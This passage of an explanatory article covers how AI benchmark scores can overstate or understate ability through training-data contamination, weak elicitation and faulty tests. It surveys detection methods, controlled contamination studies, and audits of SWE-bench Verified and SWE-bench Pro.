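# Measuring what AI systems can do versus what they were trained on

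## What a test score can show about ability

Developers, customers and governments judge AI systems largely by test scores. An evaluator gives a system a set of tasks, marks the results and reports a figure such as "70% correct", which readers take as a measure of what the system can do. The score can overstate or understate that ability. If the training data included the test questions or very similar ones, a high score may reflect preparation for that test more than wider ability. A system may also score low because the evaluator put in too little effort, for example by writing a clumsy instruction or leaving out tools the system needed. Researchers who work on these problems borrow much of their vocabulary from psychology and educational testing, where people have argued for over a century about what test results mean.

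Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Developers train one in stages. In *pretraining*, they run enormous quantities of text through the model, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability it gives to the text that actually came next. In *fine-tuning*, they continue training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that got better grades more likely. The second International AI Safety Report, which the blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes, attributes a growing share of recent gains to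 techniques used after the initial training. Test material can get in at any stage. A web page in the pretraining data may contain a published exam with its answers, and a developer may pick reinforcement-learning tasks because they resemble a popular test.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, had tired of AI researchers' grand promises and began to organize the field around shared, concrete problems. Researchers built their systems with the same data and were scored on data withheld from them. The paper's standard example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that a program must identify. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right. Such benchmarks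 came with their own training sets, so the training data was separate from the test items by design. Developers of language models train on whatever text they can gather, which may include test items, so evaluators can no longer assume this separation.

During a test, the model runs inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, though headlines usually mention only the model.

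### Performance and competence

*Performance* is what a system did on a given test under given conditions. *Competence* is the ability that someone infers from that performance, and that should also show on other tasks of the same kind. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines had neglected it. Firestone defines competence slightly more strongly, as what a system knows, meaning its internal rules and states, and performance as how it behaves when prompted to express that knowledge. For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim".

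Psychologists have had to take this seriously because infants and animals cannot sit ordinary exams. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for what gravity will do, and an observer might conclude that they do not know that unsupported objects fall. But perhaps they just have poor motor control. So experimenters took the hands out of it and showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. With chimpanzees the result went the other way. They lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some vocabulary and short phrases but never the syntax. Since the obvious obstacle was gone, Firestone thinks one can more safely conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. (Only more safely.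 Some less obvious obstacle may have remained.)

Firestone's machine examples are image classifiers from the 2010s, which have long been overtaken, but his reasoning still applies. Some of those networks confidently labelled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which seemed to show that they did not see as people do. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of the same labels, people chose the network's answer more often than chance would predict. Another case is harder to interpret. When shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, most networks answered "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on images in which only shape helped identify the object, and these networks answered "cat". The new training may have taught the networks to use shape, or it may have revealed, as Firestone concludes,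 that they could use it all along and had never needed to. The same doubt arises whenever an evaluator trains a model further to find out what it can do.

A language model's test score can understate or overstate its ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank in which incidental demands of a task hid what models could do. Success on hard problems also supports fewer conclusions about a model than it would about a person. According to the International AI Safety Report, leading systems have achieved gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but such models still fail at tasks as simple as counting objects, according to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

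### Validity as an argument

Testing specialists use the term *validity* for the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score, such as a claim about ability. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give the scores and what they do based on that meaning, not to the test itself. For example, a written driving exam may be good evidence that a candidate knows the road signs but very poor evidence that she can park.

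Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), treated validation as the building and checking of an argument. First state the conclusion and everything it depends on; then look for evidence for and against each of those things, and cut the conclusion back if the evidence runs out. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, divides the route into four inferences. Suppose a hospital is considering a model that did well on a medical exam:

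- **Scoring:** the marks correctly record which answers were right.
- **Generalization:** the model would do about as well on other questions of the same exam.
- **Extrapolation:** doing well on the exam goes with doing well on real patients.
- **Implications:** the hospital should therefore use the model, for these purposes and under this supervision.

Each can fail while the others hold. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) tests extrapolation by comparing MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short clinical descriptions, with notes and decisions from real patient records, to see whether success on MedQA reflects ability on the real records.

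The generalization inference has a simple mathematical form. Let the benchmark contain $n$ items, each a question $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, and let $\ell$ be a rule that gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The measured error of a model $f$ is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

whereas the quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over the whole population of items from which the test was a sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for treating the measured error as an estimate of the expected one. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from a single population. And there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes do (some dependence between model and test data is survivable, at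 the price of wider error margins), but even the full set supports a conclusion only about more items of the same sort. To get from "it does well on this benchmark" to "it can reason", one needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$: the measurement $M$ and the assumptions $A$ together imply the inference $I$.

Benchmark authors often leave $A$ unstated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), also citing Bean and colleagues, reports that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and that slightly under half had no reported validation. It concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. If Messick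 is right, that goes too far, because a benchmark with no stated validation may still support some modest conclusion. *EvalSafetyGap* allows for this, since a test can usefully detect the effect of a change to a model even when it would be a poor label for a broad ability.

### Two errors in one number

Messick described how something irrelevant to the ability being tested can raise or lower a score. Familiar material makes a test too easy, so a musician who has already practiced the piece set for a sight-reading exam will get a score that is "invalidly high" as a measure of sight-reading. Extraneous demands make a test too hard. If an exam in a school subject requires a lot of difficult reading, poor readers will get scores that are "invalidly low" as measures of what they know about the subject.

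For AI models, the main source of undeserved ease is *training coverage*, the extent to which the training data included the test items, their equivalents or the kind of task tested. A main source of undeserved difficulty is weak *elicitation*. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, repeated sampling or further training that an evaluator uses to get a model's best performance, and the *elicitation gap* is the difference between the measured score and the score the model could reach with better elicitation. Both can distort the same score as a measure of competence, coverage by raising it and weak elicitation by lowering it.

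In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 items, 30 of which were in a model's training data. The model gets 95% of those 30 right and 60% of the other 70, averaged over repeated runs. The evaluator then switches to a harness with better tools, which raises the score on the unseen items to 75% and leaves the score on the seen items at 95%.

| Items | First harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
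| 30 in the training data | 95% | 95% |
| 70 not in the training data | 60% | 75% |
| All 100 (the reported score) | 70.5% | 81% |

If $c$ is the share of items in the training data, $a$ the success rate on them and $u$ the success rate on the rest, the reported score is $S = ca + (1-c)u$. It exceeds the success rate on unseen items by $S - u = c(a-u)$, which here is $0.3 \times 35 = 10.5$ percentage points. So 70.5% is too high as an estimate of how often this model, used in this way, would solve a new item of the same sort; 60% is a better estimate. It is also at least 4.5 points too low as an estimate of how often the model could solve a new item if properly equipped, which is at least 75%. Someone who hears only that the score rose from 70.5% to 81% may well assume that the developer has released a better model, although the model is the same. A rival model that had seen none of the items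 and scored 68% in the first harness would rank lower on the published table despite being better at new items.

Evaluators can seldom separate seen and unseen items this cleanly, because finding test items in training data is difficult. The 30 seen items may also have been easier to begin with, for example because they were older and more widely copied. In that case, their presence in the training data explains only part of the 35-point difference. The 60% score is based on 70 items, so its standard error is up to about 6 points.

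### Three users of a score

Which of these figures matters depends on who is asking and what they want to measure. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability relative to a chosen family of tasks and a rule for summarizing the results across it, such as the average or the worst case. Changing the family or the rule therefore changes the capability, even when the model stays the same.

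A buyer wants to know whether the model will work on her tasks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, point out that if the goal is an algorithm that drives a car safely, it is reasonable to test it on driving, as people do with human drivers. Its general spatial reasoning doesn't matter for that purpose. Training on the tested tasks is then not a defect, provided that the training covers the tasks the buyer will bring. Suppose that 80% of her workload consists of tasks like the 30 covered items and the rest is new. In the first harness she can expect about $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 60 = 88\%$ success, well above the reported score. Messick allowed for this case in human testing. If a job requires reading as well as subject knowledge, and the test exists only to predict success in the job, the reading in the test is relevant. But a model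 that has only stored the answers to 30 published questions helps only a buyer whose customers ask those questions. The buyer should also look at the column for the harness she will use.

A buyer who wants to use a model for many kinds of work may need many more test samples. Wu and colleagues prove that if $m$ working environments have nothing in common, estimating the model's average result in every one to within $\varepsilon$ can require a number of samples that grows in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$. In effect, the buyer has to test each environment separately. If the environments overlap, using the same samples for several of them can greatly reduce the number needed.

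A scientist wants to know whether the ability generalizes, so for her the covered items are the problem. Wang and colleagues contrast the driving test with asking whether a system can handle several different tasks that require spatial reasoning, such as navigating a new place, recognizing a rotated shape and drawing up plans for an engine. In the example, the relevant figures for her are 60% and 75%, and even these are weak evidence about tasks unlike the benchmark's. Schools face a related problem when they try to separate coaching from readiness to learn. Some scientific claims are stronger still. The claim that a model can add applies to every pair of numbers, and all the model's errors could fall on a few pairs that nobody tried. Wu and colleagues show that for broad classes of model, testing from the outside cannot in general certify such a claim. The evaluator also needs to know something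 about how the model's structure relates to the tasks.

A safety evaluator wants to know the most that the model could do, because a user with bad intentions may put more work into the prompts and tools than the evaluator did. If the 100 items were themselves the dangerous tasks, the relevant figure would be 81%, with the covered items included, because a harmful procedure that a model learned from its training data is as usable as one that it worked out. That figure would be a minimum, since it was measured with one particular harness and somebody else may find a better one. If the items only stood in for other dangerous tasks, the covered ones would exaggerate the danger. Low scores are weak evidence of safety, just as dropped toys are weak evidence about what infants know, because obstacles other than a lack of ability could have produced them. They become stronger evidence only as the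 evaluator removes those obstacles.

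## Finding test items in the training data

In the example of the 100-item benchmark, the evaluator knew which 30 items the model had trained on, but real evaluators have to find this out. They can look for *contamination*, the presence of test items or their equivalents in training data, by searching the data itself or by testing the finished model's behaviour. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, but outsiders can still test the models.

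### Searching the data

The most widely used method looks for runs of words that a test item shares with the training data. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, flagged a test item if any 13 consecutive words in it also occurred in the training data, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The invented item "A farmer has seventeen sheep, and all but nine of them run away overnight" has 14 words, so it contains two 13-word sequences, one starting at "a" and one at "farmer". A web page that repeats the sentence matches both. If the page has "eight" instead of "nine", neither matches, because both sequences include the changed word. Yet anyone who read that page has seen the puzzle. Longer items contain more sequences, but changing one word in every 13 prevents any match. OpenAI's later rule for GPT-4, a shared run of 50 characters, has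 the same weakness, and *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) warns that small differences let copies go undetected.

The method also flags items whose answers are not in the training data. More than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks shared a sequence with GPT-3's training data, but when Brown and colleagues inspected the matches, they found only the source passages, never the questions with their answers. Their filter for removing test items also had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books, and by the time they noticed, retraining the model would have cost too much.

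Embedding search copes better with rewording. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The searcher computes one list $u$ for the test item and one list $v$ for each training passage, and compares them by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which reaches 1 when the two point in the same direction. The page with eight sheep would now score very high. So might a different puzzle about a farmer and his sheep that needs a different method, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, and any choice trades false alarms against misses. In practice such filters still leave in many semantic duplicates, training examples in other words that are enough to teach a model the item.

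Benchmark authors can make the search easier by putting a canary string, a long random sequence that should occur nowhere else, in every test file. A developer can then drop every document that contains the string without comparing any other text. Outsiders can use it too, since a model that completes the string from its first few characters has very probably trained on a page that contained it. The string can't identify copies that omit it, and people who paste a question into a forum usually leave it out.

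### Probing the finished model

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it trains on, and *membership inference* works backwards from that. The simplest version takes a text of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) and computes the average loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A low loss means that the model predicts the text well, which suggests that the text was in its training data. But plain or formulaic text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it. Refined versions of the test use only the least probable tokens, or compare the loss with how much a compression program can shrink the text.

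Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested membership inference on an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data held known numbers of copies of test questions. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a question the model trained on above one it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods scored between 0.52 and 0.56 for questions with one copy in the data, between 0.66 and 0.79 with 16 copies, and at least 0.98 with 64 or more. Membership inference therefore detects heavily repeated questions but is nearly useless for a question that appears only once.

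A whole benchmark offers more evidence than a single question. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, used the order of the items. If a benchmark's public file lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that never trained on the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. A model that did train on it may have learned which question follows which. The tester therefore computes the probability of the whole file in its public order and again after each of $m$ random shuffles. If $k$ of the shuffled versions turn out more probable than the public one, then

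$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

estimates how often a model that had never met the file would give a result this extreme. With 99 shuffles the lowest possible value is 0.01, and stronger evidence would need absurd numbers of shuffles. Oren and colleagues got round this by cutting the file into some 50 blocks. In each block they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the public order, and then they tested whether the mean of these differences was above zero.

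The method was checked on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text containing ten planted test sets, most of about 1,000 items. It missed the three test sets that occurred once and detected all seven that occurred ten times or more, with $p$ below one in ten billion. In a further run, detection became reliable at about four copies. The method found little sign of widespread copying in well-known open models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later ran the same test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model but one.

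A flag proves that a model trained on a file only if the published order of the file's questions was arbitrary, which is hard to establish for a file someone else made. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects, because the test also flagged them for models that could not have trained on them. The test also detects only verbatim copies of a file, so it would miss a benchmark whose questions were scattered or reworded in the training data.

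The last method needs only a chat window. The tester shows the model a multiple-choice question, tells it which answer is correct, hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to write the hidden text. Knowing the subject helps little with the exact wording of a wrong answer, so an exact match suggests that the model trained on the question. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, tried this on 513 MMLU questions, and five of their six models reproduced between 13% and 21% of the hidden options word for word. Some of those will have been guessable, such as a missing 8 when the other options are 2, 4 and 6. Their headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, is much weaker evidence. It counts every question in which a model restored one missing word, which a good reader can often do from context. It also includes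 a model that had the highest rate of partial matches but no exact ones, which looks more like a scoring fault than a kind of memorization.

| Method | What the tester needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence matching | Training data | Reworded copies |
| Embedding search | Training data | Copies below the chosen cut-off |
| Marker strings | Training data, or a model that completes the string | Copies that have lost the marker |
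| Membership inference | Token probabilities | Items with few copies |
| Item-order test | Token probabilities | Single, scattered or reworded copies |
| Masked options | Ordinary access to the model | Items whose wording the model did not retain |

### Why seen and unseen items are hard to compare

After sorting the items, an evaluator can compare scores on the flagged and clean groups. Brown and colleagues did this for each benchmark because GPT-3 had trained on some of its test material. On most benchmarks, the model did about as well on the clean items as on the whole set, but on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it got 89.9% of the flagged items right and 79.3% of the clean ones.

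A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar pattern, so memorization may not explain the ten-point difference. Brown and colleagues suspected that the people who wrote PIQA had copied some examples from web pages and that the copied examples were easier. They could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk. The problem was clearer in their reversed-words test, where most of the items that matched the training data were trivial ones such as "kayak = kayak", so removing them made the test harder.

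In the notation of the 100-item example, $a$ is the success rate on covered items and $u$ the rate on the rest. Let $a_0$ be the rate the model would have had on the covered items if it had never trained on them. Then

$$a - u = (a - a_0) + (a_0 - u)$$

The first bracket is the effect of exposure and the second is a difference in difficulty. The evaluator observes only $a$ and $u$, which were 95% and 60%. If $a_0$ was 80%, exposure accounts for 15 of the 35 points, and the model would have scored $0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 60 = 66\%$ without contamination. Dropping the covered items gives 60%, which is too low. If the covered items were hard ones and $a_0$ was only 40%, the model would have scored 54% without contamination, so 60% is too high.

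Models can also score lower on questions they appear to have memorized. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted an MMLU question as memorized if a model could write out its answer options from the question alone. On average, the accuracy of three open models of about 7 billion parameters was 47.2% lower on these questions than on the rest. Xu and colleagues conclude that models learn some material by rote without understanding it. They note that few of the memorized questions belong to a harder selection from MMLU, so difficulty does not obviously explain the gap. They may be right, but their rule may also have selected an unusual set of questions. Some MMLU questions offer only combinations of "true" and "false" as options, which a model could write out without having seen the question before. Such a comparison therefore does not show that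 exposure lowers scores.

In a controlled training run, the experimenter randomly chooses which test items go into the training data. The included and excluded items are then equally hard on average, so the gap between the model's scores on them measures the effect of exposure, apart from chance. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra passages, including questions from several benchmarks. Each question was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They found that memorization depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus, and that models can forget text that occurs only early in training.

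Developers could build such a lottery into their own models. Wei and colleagues, in their work on correcting scores, propose that developers insert some test items on purpose at known rates and use them to learn how memorized items look. Suppose that $p_i$ is the estimated chance that item $i$ is contaminated, $q_i$ the estimated chance that an uncontaminated model would get it right, and $y_i$ the observed result, 1 or 0. The corrected score is then

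$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i q_i + (1-p_i)\,y_i\right]$$

An item that is almost certainly clean keeps its observed result, while one that is almost certainly contaminated gets the estimate. Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate $p_i$. Estimating $q_i$ is harder, and two of the predictors tested were off by about 20 percentage points on the easiest and hardest MMLU questions. The correction also requires a developer who is willing to insert the items and disclose this.

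### How much a known number of copies helps

Most controlled studies used multiple-choice or classification tests, where the model only has to rank a few short answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (January 2026) studied MATH, a benchmark that requires written solutions. Its test set has 5,000 competition problems with full solutions. They trained models from scratch using the architecture of Qwen 3, Alibaba's open model family, in five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters. They included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set in the training text and trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

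With up to about ten copies of the test problems in the training data, the models scored almost nothing, much as they did with no copies. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The models had not learned to do the mathematics, because accuracy fell back to between 0.00% and 0.04% when the experimenters reworded the problems and kept the numbers, or kept the wording and changed the numbers.

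The loss on the reference solutions responded much sooner than the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training, $R$ is the number of copies and $E(R)$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. With no copies, $E$ came out at 3.594. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy had a loss below that. Taken literally, one copy is worth more than an infinite amount of honest training. But the limit is an extrapolation from very small models, and the loss measures how probable the model finds the official solution. At one copy the models still could not produce correct answers.

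*Sampling temperature* sets how much chance enters when a model picks its next token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with few or no copies. It cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, down to the level of uncontaminated ones. Higher temperatures disrupt recitation because a single wrong token can derail it. If a model has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it gets through 100 tokens about 37% of the time and through 400 tokens about 2% of the time. In the experiment, the largest model with 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens when the temperature rose from 0 to 1, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. At low temperature, heavily contaminated models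 recited long solutions almost as well as short ones. Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum", but it also lowered the scores of uncontaminated models, so a drop is weak evidence of contamination unless it is much larger than a clean model's.

Later training can hide the contamination. Continued pretraining on fresh text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of contaminated ones, because it diluted the copies. The effect switched from lowering loss to raising it at about 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter models and at one copy in the 93-million-parameter models. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models with fewer than ten copies and raised the test loss of models with more. The more contaminated models were still learning, since their loss on altered problems mostly improved, but they were forgetting the memorized solutions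 faster. An evaluator who tests only the finished model may therefore find little trace of the copies it was trained on earlier.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to large models. For the 344-million-parameter model, 100 copies make up about 2% of all its training text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size that Meta used for Llama 3, the same share would require more than 200,000 copies of the test set. If the effect depends on the share, as the Hubble results suggest, accidental contamination rarely gets near that level. But larger models memorize from fewer repetitions. A large model may also combine a partly remembered solution with real competence, which the experiment couldn't test because its small models had no mathematical ability and could only recite or fail.

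Training a model for every dose is expensive. *Training-data attribution* instead uses the parameters of a finished model to estimate how much the probability of a given answer would have changed if the developer had given a particular training document slightly more or less weight. Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this to factual and reasoning questions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). Documents that contained the fact influenced the factual answers, while documents that showed a procedure for that kind of problem, such as a worked calculation with other numbers, influenced the answers to reasoning questions. A search for copied answers would miss these procedural documents, even though they helped prepare the model for the question. The method requires both the training data and the model's parameters, and nobody has confirmed its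 estimates of influence by retraining a large model without the documents.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 public software projects written in Python. Each problem is a real bug report or request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write the change. Hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. Scores on this selection, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

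In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports two defects. The first is in the tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description did not mention. For example, one task could be passed only by a solution containing a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never gave that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such task was based on a code change that fixed three issues, but its description covered only one, so models fixed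 that one and failed.

The second defect is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included the software version that had introduced a parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each task, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only its identification number.

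This establishes that all three models trained on some of the material, but not how many tasks were affected or how many points exposure added. OpenAI says that models which had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but that comparison has the weakness described above. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores. However, OpenAI's own model was among the three, and anyone can compare the fixes the models recited with the originals.

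Overly strict tests lower a score by rejecting correct work, while exposure to the test items raises it. These effects do not simply cancel, because exposure helps most where the tests are unfair. A programmer who has never seen the fix cannot guess a function name that the task does not mention, but a model that remembers the fix can supply it. About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, so a solver that failed only those would score 83.6%, not far above the best result at the time. Near that level, a model can outscore a better programmer by remembering more. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved account for 6.2 points, about as much as the gain of the previous six months, though OpenAI did not show that memory explains all of them.

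OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer and milder signs of contamination in OpenAI's probing. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a new audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

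Strict tests and incomplete descriptions were again common, but some tests were too lax and let unfinished fixes pass, so faulty tests can raise a score as well as lower it. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Many of those points could have come from lax tests and others from lucky guesses or remembered fixes, but the audit did not separate these causes.

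## Training on the kind of task that is tested

A developer could remove every copy of the test items from the training data and still raise the score by training the model on similar problems. In the example of the 100-item benchmark, the model solved 60% of the items that were not in its training data. Suppose the developer had also trained it on thousands of other problems in the same format, solvable by the same few methods. A search for copies would not find these problems, because none of them is a test item, and dropping the 30 covered items from the score would not remove the effect of this extra training. Without it, the model might have solved 45% of the remaining items instead of 60%.

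Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this practice *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Some developers do it openly, by mixing questions and answers into the pretraining text. Others do it indirectly, by trying several mixtures of training data and keeping the one with the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard it as cheating. A model that has only learned to continue web pages answers questions poorly, and developers have good reason to fix that. They compare it with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. But training on the test task does make scores harder to interpret. One model may outscore another only because it had more practice,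 and success on practised tasks is weak evidence of how a model will do on tasks it wasn't prepared for.

### Semantic duplicates in an open training set

Semantic duplicates are reworded training examples that are enough to teach a model a test item, and they resemble the test more closely than general practice material does. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training example asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

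Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and everything from the later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in all. They ran an embedding search for each test item, then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether the top matches were duplicates. Gemini judged up to 100 candidates from each of five training datasets for each item of MBPP and of CodeForces, a collection of competition programming problems. A stronger model rechecked the pairs Gemini flagged.

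The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of the CodeForces items. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces items, so checking only that match would have missed most of the items with duplicates. Standard filters caught very few of the duplicate pairs. The best single method, the 50-character rule that OpenAI used for GPT-4, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. These rates may slightly understate what the filters can catch, since the Olmo team had already run a word-sequence filter over its data and may have removed the easy cases.

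The 76% figure may be too high, because an item counts as duplicated if the judge accepts even one of its many candidates. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of pairs would give 63% of items at least one false match after 100 independent pairs per item. When Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand, they found that the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The recheck will have removed some of these errors. The judge also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which allows for missed pairs but not for false matches. The errors hardly matter for MBPP, because the judge accepted about 40% of the candidates sampled from the top 0.1% of matches.

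Finding duplicates doesn't establish that a score is undeserved. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems are different tasks that share only the algorithm. A student who learned that algorithm from a textbook and then saw that it also applies to 0s and 1s would get credit for understanding it. MBPP also includes exercises such as computing the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code is bound to contain in some form. Finding out whether a score is undeserved requires training a model on duplicates and seeing what else it gets better at.

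### Gains that stay within one benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a *control benchmark*, a second test of the same ability, much as education researchers check a rise in school scores against another exam. They call a gain *shallow generalization* if it extends to the unseen items of the same benchmark but not to the control.

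The clearest result came from the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR. Each is a long story generated from a logical plan that determines which of two suspects had the means, motive and opportunity. To make duplicates, the experimenters generated a new story from the same plan or changed details that did not affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for each duplicate, and the experimenters trained Olmo 3 on the duplicates together with this reasoning.

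| Benchmark and training material | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, new stories from the same plans | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
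| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

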